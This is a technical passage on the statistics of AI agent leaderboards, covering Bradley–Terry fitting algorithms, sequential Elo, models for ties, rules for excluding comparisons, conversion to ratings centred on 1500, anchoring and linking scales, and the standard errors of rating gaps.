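In his simulations of 1,000 players and 50,000 games, this version needed 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. On five real datasets without ties, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 3.4 to 41.

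The faster version may never settle if the program updates all the worths at the same time, as Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose there are only two agents and A beat B three times out of four, so that Newman's formula sets A's worth to three times B's, and B's to a third of A's. Starting from 1 and 1, a program that updates A first gets 3 for A and then 3/3 = 1 for B, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 1 after one round. A program that updates both from the old values gets 3 and 1/3, a ratio of 9 to 1, then returns to 1 and 1 in the next round and repeats this cycle forever.

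Newton's method uses the curvature of the log-likelihood as well as its slope:

1. Set every strength to 0.
2. For each agent, calculate the slope: observed wins minus expected wins, minus rθᵢ if there is a penalty.
3. Build a square table H with one row and one column per agent. The entry for two different agents is −nᵢⱼPᵢⱼ(1 − Pᵢⱼ). Each diagonal entry is r plus the sum of nᵢⱼPᵢⱼ(1 − Pᵢⱼ) over the agent's opponents.
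4. Solve the linear equations H × change = slope, and add the changes to the strengths.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the largest change is negligible.

Kovuru and Jannu's example took five rounds to reach a tolerance of one ten-billionth. After only two rounds, the three methods compare as follows, with the strengths shifted to average zero:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo | 0.595 | 0.260 | 0.008 | −0.246 | −0.617 |
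| Newman | 0.797 | 0.296 | −0.040 | −0.347 | −0.707 |
| Newton | 0.803 | 0.287 | −0.045 | −0.339 | −0.706 |
| Final values | 0.804 | 0.288 | −0.045 | −0.340 | −0.707 |

Each round of Newton's method takes more computation than a round of the MM algorithm because it solves a system with as many equations as there are competitors. For Hunter's 83 remaining NASCAR drivers, a modified Newton's method needed 10 rounds and the MM algorithm 26, but the MM algorithm did about one sixty-fifth as much arithmetic in total. With a dozen agents, either method is practically instantaneous. Another advantage of Newton's method is that the table H provides standard errors. Plomecka and colleagues use Newton's method in their scheduling program, which needs a measure of how certain the order of each pair is.

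Newton's method can also overshoot. When Hunter used it, some steps failed to increase the likelihood, even though his log-likelihood was strictly concave and he started from zero. This contradicts Kovuru and Jannu's statement that strict concavity guarantees convergence from a start at zero. Hunter had to check each step and switch to an MM step whenever Newton's failed to increase the likelihood. A leaderboard program needs a similar check, especially when some agents win almost every comparison, because the curvature is then close to zero and dividing by it can produce a huge step.

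Adding a prior can slow the other methods down. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, prove that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets weaker. In Newman's data on dominance among 15 wolves, Zermelo's method took about 2,400 rounds without a prior and 49,000 with one. This is probably because the votes don't determine the zero point. If the program stops rescaling, only the prior sets it, and a weak prior moves all the strengths there very slowly. Shifting the strengths to the right average after each round would avoid most of this delay.

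### Sequential Elo as one step at a time

Chess federations traditionally update ratings after each game instead of fitting all the games together. They do this with the Elo formula, which follows from the same log-likelihood.

Take a single vote between agents i and j, and let y be 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and 1/2 for a tie. The slope of this vote's log-likelihood is y − Pᵢⱼ in θᵢ and the negative of that in θⱼ. Stochastic gradient ascent is a method that climbs a sum by taking a small step up the slope of one term at a time. With a step size of η, the update is

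θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(y − Pᵢⱼ)
θⱼ ← θⱼ − η(y − Pᵢⱼ)

One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 rating points. Multiplying both sides by this number gives the Elo update:

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + K(y − Pᵢⱼ)

Here K is 173.7η. With K = 32, a traditional value for new chess players, the winner of a comparison between equally rated agents gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An agent rated 400 points above its opponent gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

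The joint fit compares every vote with the same final strengths, while Elo compares each vote with the ratings at that moment, so the order of the votes affects Elo ratings. Suppose A and B start level, K is 32, and A wins the first five comparisons and loses the next five. The wins put A 134 points ahead, with each win adding less than the one before because A was more strongly expected to win. A is the clear favourite when the losses begin, so they take away more than the wins added, and A finishes 50 points behind. If the losses had come first, A would have finished 50 points ahead. The joint fit gives the two agents equal strength in both cases.

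In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how the order of votes affects chatbots' Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models and recalculated the ratings after shuffling the votes into different orders. When one model won at least 60% of the time, the ranking was stable. When the win rates were close to 50%, a single order could put the weaker model on top, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 random orders made the ratings much more stable.

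Averaging over shuffles does not help if K is too small. In another of their simulations, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1 and 100 shuffles, the average ratings were 1434 for A and 1454 for B, the wrong order. B had gained points from C, and A's rating moved too slowly to catch up. With K = 16, A came out ahead, 1460 to 1453. The joint fit does not require choosing K or averaging over orders, so it is the better basis for a published ranking of agents that do not change.

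Sequential Elo is more useful when competitors' strengths change. A chess player improves or declines over the years, and old games gradually lose their influence on an Elo rating. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe sequential Elo's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback, because the ratings adapt when the data change but keep fluctuating when they do not. A fixed version of an agent does not improve or decline over time. When the software around a model changes, Plomecka and colleagues enter it as a new competitor and refit all the results together. Elo would have an advantage if a developer replaced the model behind an existing name without announcing it, because a joint fit would average the old and new versions.

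The sequential update is also fast, since it changes only two numbers per vote. CoArena uses it to show voters the effect of their vote immediately. Kovuru and Jannu start with K = 48 for a new agent and reduce it towards 12 as votes accumulate, so a new agent's rating changes faster than an established one's. In their simulation of 600 votes, the sequential rating followed the jointly fitted one but fluctuated more. There is also no simple way to remove a vote from the sequential rating if a moderator later rejects it, because every later update depended on it. The published CoArena rating therefore comes from a joint fit, which in their example configuration runs every 30 seconds and takes about one second.

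## Ties, double failures and discarded comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to a tie, because the two agents' chances of winning add up to 100%. But two agents often both complete a task or both fail it, and voters then need a way to express no preference. A platform can count a tie as half a win for each agent, drop it, or fit a larger model that predicts ties as well as wins.

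Counting ties as half-wins and dropping them can produce very different ratings from the same votes. Suppose that in 100 comparisons agent A wins 30, agent B wins 10 and 60 are ties. If ties count as half-wins, A scores 60 and B scores 40, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A is 70 rating points ahead. If the platform drops the ties, A has 30 wins to B's 10, so the odds are 3 to 1 and A is 191 points ahead.

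### The Rao–Kupper threshold

Rao and Kupper proposed a model in 1967 in which the voter perceives a noisy difference in quality, as in Thurstone's account, but names a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold η. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write the model in terms of worths, with ν = e^η:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + νpⱼ)

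P(j beats i) = pⱼ / (νpᵢ + pⱼ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)pᵢpⱼ / [(pᵢ + νpⱼ)(νpᵢ + pⱼ)]

If the threshold is zero, ν is 1, ties have no chance of occurring and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model returns.

In the example, A's 30% chance of winning requires p_A/(νp_B) = 3/7, and B's 10% chance requires p_B/(νp_A) = 1/9. Dividing the first equation by the second gives (p_A/p_B)² = 27/7. A's worth is therefore 1.96 times B's, a gap of 117 points. The threshold is 264 points, more than twice A's lead, so most comparisons end in a tie.

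### Davidson's tie parameter

Davidson's model of 1970 builds on Luce's choice axiom. It treats a tie as a third option, whose presence must not change the odds between the other two. With δ as the tie parameter, the probabilities are

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ + δ√(pᵢpⱼ))

P(tie) = δ√(pᵢpⱼ) / (pᵢ + pⱼ + δ√(pᵢpⱼ))

The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is p_A/p_B, so 30 wins to 10 again give odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of 191 points. The tie parameter is 3.46.

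Both models make ties more likely between agents of similar strength. Both reproduce the 30, 10 and 60 exactly, so votes on a single pair cannot show which model is right. Their predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. With the tie parameters from this example, if the stronger agent wins 80% of comparisons outright, the weaker agent wins about 1 in 85 under Rao–Kupper and 1 in 250 under Davidson.

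### Why the gaps differ

Each method implies a different answer to what would have happened if the voters had been unable to declare a tie:

| Method | Implied split of the 60 ties, A to B | A's share of all 100 | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 30 to 30 | 60% | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper | 36 to 24 | 66% | 117 |
| Davidson, or ties dropped | 45 to 15 | 75% | 191 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each agent treats it as evidence that the agents are equal. Under the Rao–Kupper model, voters who declare a tie still lean slightly one way, and more of them lean towards the stronger agent. Under the Davidson model, these voters would split in the same proportion as the decided voters if they had to choose.

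The third column shows the percentage that the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives for each rating gap. For half-wins, this is A's average score when a tie is worth half a point. For Rao–Kupper, it is A's chance of winning a forced choice, and for the last row it is A's share of decisive votes. A's chance of winning outright is 30% in every case, so anyone who publishes one of these percentages on a leaderboard as a "win probability" needs to explain how ties are treated.

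The method of handling ties can also change the order of the agents. Suppose X and Y each meet B 100 times. X wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, while Y wins 65, loses 35 and never ties. If ties are dropped, X ranks first, at 191 points above B, and Y is 108 above. Counting each tie as half a win lowers X to 70 points above B and leaves Y at 108, so Y ranks first.

Davidson's model also ranks Y first, even though it gave the same result as dropping the ties when there were only two agents. All pairs now share one tie parameter, so frequent ties between two agents count as evidence that they are close. As in the basic model, the fit matches each agent's expected score to its observed score, and both scores count a tie as half a win. Y ranks above X because it scored 65 and X scored 60.

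The effect is smaller when ties are less common. Kovuru and Jannu do not say how much half-wins matter in their five-agent example, where 29 of the 211 invented votes are ties. Refitting those votes puts A ahead of E by 263 points with half-wins, 309 with the ties dropped and 311 with Davidson's model. All three methods rank the five agents in the same order.

### Ties in chatbot votes

Ameli and colleagues tested these models on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes between 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. With one tie parameter for all pairs, both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Some pairs evidently tie more or less often than expected from their difference in strength, as X and Y do in the example above.

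Ameli and colleagues then gave each pair its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. This cut the errors on ties about a hundredfold. Some of that improvement comes from the model's flexibility, since the version behind their main ranking uses 20 numbers per chatbot to describe ties, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 pairs. But they also report better predictions.

The rankings differed much less across the models than the fit did. The top chatbots kept stable positions, while those lower down moved more. This is somewhat reassuring for agent platforms, which have too few votes to fit thousands of tie parameters. But agents may tie more often than chatbots, and the choice of method still affects the size of rating gaps even where it doesn't change the order.

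### When both attempts are bad

A "both bad" vote expresses no preference, like a tie, but it also means that neither attempt was acceptable. The ratings lose this second fact because they depend only on differences between agents.

To see how much can disappear, suppose again that voters care only whether each attempt succeeded. In one pair, A completes 90% of its tasks and B 75%. In another, C completes 25% and D 10%. If the runs succeed or fail independently, the outcomes are:

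| | First agent wins | Second agent wins | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 22.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| C against D | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 67.5% |

Suppose one pair of agents usually works and another pair usually doesn't, but the two pairs have identical results when "both bad" counts as a tie. Every method then gives both pairs the same rating gap, and only the number of "both bad" votes shows which pair usually works. A leaderboard should therefore publish that number beside the ratings.

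Platforms handle these votes differently. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write code to produce finished videos. It gave nine agents 239 tasks, with an hour for each, then asked voters to compare pairs of the resulting videos.

| Platform | Tie | "Both bad" |
|---|---|---|
| CoArena | Half a win each | Half a win each, under a separate label |
| 3D GameDev Arena | Half a win each | Half a win each, under a separate label |
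| VibeVideoBench | Left out of the fit | Left out of the fit |
| BrowserArena | Kept | Ignored |

Anupam and colleagues ignore "both bad" on BrowserArena because they want to measure partial progress when both agents fail. That works if voters who dislike both attempts still pick the better one. If the platform just deletes their votes, those votes provide no information about partial progress, and the rating gap grows. In the 30/10/60 example, suppose 40 of the 60 votes without a preference were "both bad". Deleting them leaves 30 wins, 10 losses and 20 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the gap rises from 70 points to 120.

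Automated scores may not recover the missing information either. Diao and colleagues had AI models score the same videos from 1 to 5. Pairs that voters called "both bad" averaged 3.81, almost the same as the 3.83 for pairs with a clear winner.

Some ties come from combining votes. When several people judge one comparison, a side wins in CoArena only if it has more votes than the other side and more than the ties and "both bad" votes combined. One vote for A, one tie and one "both bad" therefore produce a tie. CoArena and 3D GameDev Arena both leave out responses from voters who decline to judge.

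### Which comparisons to exclude

A platform also has to discard comparisons that were unfair or that nobody judged properly. Besides those that reveal a model's name, Kovuru and Jannu exclude a comparison if:

- one agent has no run record or no trajectory;
- the task's author stopped one of the runs early;
- the agents had different step budgets;
- no valid vote remains.

Votes are discarded if the voter withdrew them, failed checks with known answers, or voted in less time than it takes to read the two results. The last rule catches careless clicking, but a voter who reads both results without watching either replay can still pass.

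Milder problems reduce a vote's weight instead. CoArena shuffles the left and right positions, so a voter who keeps choosing the left side is probably responding to position. The platform can reduce the weight of such a voter, or of one who often votes too fast, to as little as a tenth of normal. It also drops the vote of a task's author if anyone else has voted.

Exclusions can remove a large part of the data. Anupam and colleagues approved 213 responses and kept 109, losing the rest to outages, logging problems and invalid responses. Random losses only make the ratings less precise. But if one model's provider had more outages during difficult tasks, that model's rating would be too high. CoArena publishes a count of every exclusion, which helps readers spot such problems, especially if the counts are broken down by agent.

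### Infrastructure faults and agent failures

If a cloud machine fails to start, the agent can't attempt the task, and the platform should rerun or discard the comparison. If the agent runs out of time because it worked too slowly, the failure is part of its performance. Bai and colleagues apply this distinction in their automated tests of games. They leave out a requirement if its test breaks, but they keep the zero score of a game that fails its requirements.

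The cause of a failed run can be hard to identify. Diao and colleagues repeated runs lost to infrastructure faults, then read the records of the 224 runs that still produced no playable video. In 169 of them, the agent started its final render too late, rendered too slowly or never started. Another 33 froze partway through rendering because the agents' own scripts sent frames to a video program without reading its error messages, until both programs were stuck waiting. These freezes look like infrastructure faults, and classing them that way would have helped only the two Gemini agents that produced all 33.

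CoArena's rule has a similar weakness. It treats a missing trajectory as an outage, but an agent whose own software crashes before its first action also leaves no trajectory. To tell the two apart, platforms can check whether another agent would have hit the same fault on the same machine. They should also decide what counts as a fault before they know who won, or they could excuse a favoured agent's failures.

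### How removals bias the ratings

Excluding genuine failures raises the ratings of unreliable agents. VibeVideoBench voters saw only pairs in which both videos played. Gemini 4 Argon delivered 184 of its 239 videos and is rated 1081, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash delivered 236 and is rated 1022. Taken at face value, the 59-point gap means voters who prefer one of the two videos choose Argon's 58% of the time.

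If a missing video lost to a playable one and the two agents failed independently, Argon would win about 45% of comparisons and DeepSeek 54%, which would turn Argon's 59-point lead into a deficit of about 31 points. Argon also drops in the ranking based on the AI judges' scores, from fourth when only delivered videos count to seventh when missing videos score zero. Diao and colleagues report both rankings because the first measures the quality of finished work and the second also measures how likely the agent is to deliver a video.

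Removing a weak agent's comparisons can also change the ratings of the remaining agents. Suppose A beat a weak agent in 90 of 100 comparisons, B beat it in 75 of 100, and A and B split their ten comparisons with each other evenly. The full fit puts A 139 points ahead of B. Without the weak agent, only the ten direct comparisons are left, so A and B are rated equally. Kovuru and Jannu avoid this by taking a retired agent off the leaderboard but keeping its past comparisons in the fit.

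Selectively withdrawing agents biases the ratings even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a developer enters five equally good versions of an agent, and each is compared 100 times with evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well established. If the developer withdraws the four with the worst records, the remaining version's rating will be about 40 points too high on average, by luck alone. Keeping the withdrawn versions' votes in the fit does not remove this bias, so a leaderboard also needs to show how many versions the developer tried.

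## Converting strengths to ratings centred on 1500

Strengths are awkward to publish because some are always negative if they add up to zero, and few readers know what a lead of 0.516 means. Leaderboards therefore convert them to the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

This rule determines nearly the whole conversion. Odds multiply along a chain of agents, and rating gaps should add up, so the rating has to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the odds: R = c + bθ. To find b, take two agents with odds of 10 to 1. Their strengths differ by ln 10, or 2.303, and their ratings have to differ by 400, so b is 400/2.303 = 173.7. The constant c cancels out of every difference. If the strengths add up to zero, c is also the average rating, and setting it to 1500 gives

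R = 1500 + (400/ln 10) θ

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* to rate agents that play strategy board games. Wang and colleagues write theirs as 400 log₁₀(e^θ) + 1000, which differs only in the centre because log₁₀(e^θ) equals θ/ln 10. Since e^θ is the agent's worth, multiplying that worth by ten adds 400 points to the rating.

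Applied to the five agents fitted earlier from 211 invented votes, the formula gives these ratings:

| Agent | Strength | Strength × 173.7 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.804 | +139.7 | 1640 |
| B | 0.288 | +50.0 | 1550 |
| C | −0.045 | −7.8 | 1492 |
| D | −0.340 | −59.1 | 1441 |
| E | −0.707 | −122.8 | 1377 |

### From a gap in points to a win probability

Substituting ratings for strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula turns the powers of e into powers of 10:

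P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

| Gap in points | Difference in strength | Odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If ties count as half-wins, the last column is an expected score.

Between closely matched agents, each extra percentage point of win probability takes about 7 rating points. At a gap of 400, it takes about 21. Many gaps on real leaderboards are small when converted to win probabilities. On Computer Agent Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 leads with 1167 and UI-TARS-1.5 is third with 1092, so UI-TARS-1.5 should score about 39% against Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place with 829, should score about 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.

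A rating gap can also be read as a number of extra attempts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) study coding agents on tasks where a program scores every solution. They prove that the best of n independent attempts leads the best of m by 400 log₁₀(n/m) points if all the scores come from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best one comes from the group of n with probability n/(n + m), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with worths n and m. Compared with a single attempt, keeping the better of two adds about 120 points, and keeping the best of ten adds 400. This holds only if something can reliably pick out the best attempt. A scoring program can do that, but a user choosing among ten half-finished spreadsheets may not be able to.

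### Multiplying by 400 instead of 173.7

A common mistake is to multiply the strengths by 400. That factor applies to base-10 logarithms, but strengths are natural logarithms, so every gap comes out too large by a factor of ln 10, or about 2.3. For example, agent A leads B by 0.516 in strength, which converts to 90 points, but multiplying by 400 gives 206. Anyone who looks up 206 points in the table above will conclude that A beats B about 77% of the time, when the fitted model gives 63%.

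The error does not change the ranking, but comparing a large rating gap with the actual results reveals it. Agent A scored 17 out of 20 against E, or 85%. The correct gap of 263 points predicts 82%, and the stretched gap of 604 predicts 97%.

Some programs fit the model with powers of 10, so their coefficients are base-10 logarithms and the right multiplier is 400. Before converting, a developer needs to know which logarithm the fitting program uses.

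### Why 400 and 1500

Both numbers come from chess. Arpad Elo designed his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The international federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* explains that Elo kept his numbers close to the ratings American players already had under an older system. An average player had about 1500, a strong club player 2000 and a grandmaster 2500.

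Elo's basic unit was 200 points, the width of one class of players in the American system. According to ChessBase India's *the origin and accuracy of elo rating*, the scale was calibrated so that a 200-point lead gave an expected score ratio of 3 to 1. Elo assumed that a player's performance across games is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 283 points, so a player with a 200-point lead should score 76%.

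Statisticians later found that a logistic curve described chess results better. With powers of 10 and a divisor of 400, that curve keeps the old meaning of a class almost unchanged. A 200-point lead gives odds of 10^0.5, or 3.16 to 1, which lecture notes from the University at Buffalo convert to an expected score of 0.7597. Odds of exactly 3 to 1 would have required a divisor of about 419. According to a blog post on Lichess, a chess server, other numbers would work equally well, but 10 and 400 gave a scale close to the one players already had.

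The American chess federation chose 1500 as the rating of an average club player. ChessBase India calls the choice arbitrary, since shifting every rating by the same amount changes nothing of substance.

Agent leaderboards use the chess formula, but their ratings lack much of the meaning that chess players attach to the numbers. A chess rating of 2500 suggests a grandmaster because decades of games connect it to a huge pool of human players. On an agent leaderboard centred on 1500, 1500 is just the average rating of the agents the platform has listed. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents has a rating of 2143 in the zoo-building game Ark Nova, which measures how far it is ahead of eleven other AI agents but not how it would do against a person.

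A joint fit does not use the update rules of chess either. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* lists FIDE's K-factors, the multipliers in the sequential Elo update, as 40 for new players and 10 for seasoned players above 2400. In about 2.1 million games between strong players analysed in the same paper, White scored roughly 4 percentage points more than the ratings predicted, an advantage comparable to 35 rating points. Agents that play games against each other can also benefit from moving first. When people vote on two separate attempts at a task, neither agent moves first, and the nearest equivalent is a voter's preference for one side of the screen.

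Rating systems can also differ in how they convert rating gaps to expected scores. FIDE still uses Elo's original table, based on the normal curve, where a 99% expected score corresponds to a gap of 677 points. On the logistic curve, the gap is 798 points.

### Where platforms put the zero

Votes determine only the differences between agents, so every platform has to choose an anchor, the convention that fixes the scale's position. Several are in use:

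- **The average agent has 1500.** Zhang and colleagues do this separately for each of their games.
- **The average agent has 1000.** Kovuru and Jannu centre CoArena this way. The twelve published ratings on Computer Agent Arena average 1001.
- **A reference agent has 1000.** *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform for agents that search the web and write reports, fixes its own simple baseline agent at 1000. Perplexity's agent then has 1087 and GPT Researcher 1135. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives the 1000 to human professionals instead.
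- **The weakest agent has 0.** Plomecka and colleagues use this anchor within a single edition of the Game Arena leaderboard.

The choice makes a large difference to the numbers and none to the gaps. It also determines what happens when the list of agents changes. Suppose a sixth agent, F, joins the five in the example with a strength of −1.5 on the old scale, and its results fit the model so well that the differences among the others stay the same. The six strengths now average −1.5/6 = −0.25. To bring the average back to zero, the fit adds 0.25 to every strength, which is 43 points:

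| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before F joins | 1640 | 1550 | 1492 | 1441 | 1377 | |
| After F joins | 1683 | 1593 | 1536 | 1484 | 1421 | 1283 |

The exact increase is 43.4 points, but rounding makes it look like 44 for C and E. None of the five agents has improved, and A still beats B 63% of the time. A newcomer with a strength of +1.5 would instead lower each of the others' ratings by 43 points. On a leaderboard that keeps its average at 1500, an unchanged agent's rating therefore tends to fall as better agents join. Removing a weak agent from the average also lowers the others' ratings. If E left the original five, the other four would lose 31 points each.

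The other anchors react differently to the same newcomer:

| Anchor | A | B | C | D | E | Change when F joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1500 | 1640 | 1550 | 1492 | 1441 | 1377 | +43 |
| Mean of 1000 | 1140 | 1050 | 992 | 941 | 877 | +43 |
| Agent D at 1000 | 1199 | 1109 | 1051 | 1000 | 936 | 0 |
| Weakest agent at 0 | 263 | 173 | 115 | 64 | 0 | +138 |

Anchoring to the weakest agent is the least stable choice here, because F replaces E as the zero point and raises every other agent by the gap between E and F. Anchoring to a reference agent avoids this problem, as long as that agent stays on the leaderboard and its developer does not change it.

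Kovuru and Jannu still use the average, but compute it only over agents with at least 30 comparisons, so that a new agent's unreliable early estimate does not move everyone else's rating. This only postpones the shift. In the example, the five older agents' ratings would stay the same until F reached its 30th comparison, then all rise by 43 points.

### Expected win rate against the field

A platform can avoid choosing an anchor by publishing percentages. Bai and colleagues do this with the adjusted score described earlier, which averages an agent's predicted win probabilities against the other K − 1 agents:

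Score of agent i = 100/(K − 1) × Σⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Adding a constant to every strength doesn't change an agent's score, which is its average predicted win probability against the other four agents, as a percentage. Agent A's probabilities range from 62.6% to 81.9% and average 73%, so its score is 73. The other agents score 58, 49, 40 and 30. Most readers will find these scores easier to understand than ratings such as 1640 or 1377.

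Expected win rates, like ratings, depend on who else is in the field, but adding an agent can also change the gaps between win rates. When F joins, A's expected win rate rises from 73% to 76% and E's from 30% to 38%. A's lead over E shrinks from 43 percentage points to 38, although A is exactly as likely to beat E as before. The gap between their ratings stays at 263. Ratings are therefore better for comparing two particular agents, and expected win rates are better for describing how one agent does against a fixed group.

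### Ratings from separate fits

Each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so subtracting a rating on one leaderboard from a rating on another gives a meaningless number, because it includes the difference between the two zeros. Liu and colleagues, for example, rate each coding agent at several budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. To see how an agent improves with a larger budget, they fit each agent's ratings separately and set one point at the smallest budget to 1000. A good agent and a poor one therefore both start at 1000. They warn that the levels of the resulting curves cannot be compared between agents, and they fit all the agents together to find out which is better.

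Centring two fits on 1500 doesn't make their ratings comparable if the fits contain different agents, because the average rating is 1500 whether the agents are weak or strong.

Comparing ratings from separate fits can mislead even when the agents are the same. Zhang and colleagues entered the same twelve agents in ten games and fitted each game separately, setting the mean rating to 1500 each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex software, is rated 1622 in the card game Splendor and 2143 in Ark Nova. It is further ahead of the field in Ark Nova, but the 521-point difference doesn't measure how much better it plays that game. The whole field is more spread out in Ark Nova, where the best and worst agents are 1,298 points apart, compared with 379 in Splendor.

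Chance may explain part of that, because the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in ratings when luck decides more of the matches. When Zhang and colleagues split the matches of each game at random into two halves and ranked the agents on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 in Ark Nova and only 0.18 in Splendor. For an overall ranking, they average the share of opponents that each agent finished ahead of, rather than the ten ratings.

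Different judges can also change the scale. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had several AI judges compare stories written by language models, and treated each judge's ratings as a separate scale. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight AI judges compare answers from 55 chatbots that people had already voted on. Most of the judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. They tended to stretch the scale, rating strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low.

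Kargi and Salinas attribute much of the stretching to fitting all-or-nothing verdicts, which count a narrow preference as a full win. Replacing each verdict with a win probability, based on the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, reduced the average error to 17.9 points. Combining a leaderboard based on human votes with one based on AI judges may therefore require more than adding a constant to one set of ratings.

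### Linking leaderboards through shared agents

If two leaderboards have some agents in common, the differences between those agents' ratings show the offset between the two scales. Suppose a second platform rates C at 1559, D at 1508 and a new agent, G, at 1433. C and D are each rated 67 points higher there than on the first leaderboard, so subtracting 67 from G's rating puts it at 1366 on the first leaderboard's scale. That is 11 points below E, which has 1377, even though G's unadjusted rating is 56 points above E's.

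The shared agents also let us check the link. C leads D by 51 points on both platforms, which suggests that a point means the same on each. If C had led by 100 on the second, no single shift would have matched both agents. This could happen if the second platform's scale were stretched or its tasks suited C better. Detecting such a mismatch requires at least two shared agents, and more are better, because an error in one agent's rating would otherwise carry over to every converted rating.

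Elo linked two scales in this way for his first international rating list, which he described in an August 1962 article in the magazine Chess Life, reproduced in the discussion thread *Great Chess Quotes* (2019). He began with 15 leading players from three tournaments held between 1880 and 1882, and set their average to zero. He used these players as standards to rate others in later tournaments, then used those players as standards in turn, through eighty years of chess. He converted the results to the American scale only at the end. This was possible because many American masters had played both abroad and at home and because, he wrote, a given difference in rating had the same meaning on both scales. The world champion Mikhail Botvinnik's rating was 2736 on the American scale, and would have been a different number on Elo's working scale.

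When the votes are available, fitting them all together is better than shifting finished ratings. The joint fit uses every chain of comparisons between the two groups and gives more weight to agents with more votes. It assumes that each agent has the same strength on both platforms, which is doubtful if one platform allows 15 steps and the other 50.

A platform can use the same idea to keep its own ratings comparable over time. When Plomecka and colleagues update their leaderboard, they hold the average of a set of unchanged baseline models at its earlier value instead of setting the weakest agent to 0. If the five agents in the example were the baseline, with their average frozen at 1500, F would enter at 1239 and the other agents' ratings would not change. Bai and colleagues do something similar when an AI model judges the graphics of games that agents built. The judge compares each new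 game with a small set of reference games whose strengths stay fixed, so a game's score does not depend on which other games are in the pool.

A frozen anchor works only as long as the baseline agents perform as they did before. An agent that uses the live web may fail after a site changes its layout. If the baseline agents start losing for that reason and the platform still holds their average at 1500, every newcomer that beats them will get a higher rating than it would have a year earlier.

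## Uncertainty in ratings and ranks

Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it would change somewhat if the platform collected the same number of votes again with new tasks and new voters. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

### The standard error of one gap

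Suppose two agents meet only each other, n times, and A wins each comparison with probability p. From one set of n comparisons to the next, A's share of wins varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The difference in strength is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p does. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the difference:

SE = 1/√(n p(1 − p))

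The product p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, its value for evenly matched agents, so the standard error is at least 2/√n. Kovuru and Jannu convert this to rating points by multiplying by 173.7, and then by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% interval, which is at least 681/√n:

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 60 | 119 |
| 100 | 35 | 68 |
| 200 | 25 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
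| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |

If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its estimated lead is 70 points, with an interval from 1 to 140. This is barely enough to show that A is better, and its lead could be anywhere from negligible to large. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons.

The standard error formula assumes that every vote picks a winner. When ties count as half-wins, scores vary less than the formula assumes. If a third of the comparisons between two equal agents end in ties, the true standard error is about 18% smaller than the formula gives.

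### Which comparisons add the most information

One comparison provides p(1 − p) of information about the rating gap between two agents, where p is the probability that the favourite wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the favourite wins 90% of the time, so it takes nearly three times as many of the lopsided comparisons to measure the gap equally well. When the favourite wins 99% of the time, it takes about 25 times as many as for an even match. The result of a lopsided comparison is nearly certain in advance, so it usually changes the estimate very little.

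With more than two agents, the precision of a gap also depends on who met whom. If A meets B and B meets C, the variance of the gap between A and C is the sum of the variances of the two links. Where several separate routes connect two agents, their information adds up. Here are three ways to spend 200 comparisons on five evenly matched agents:

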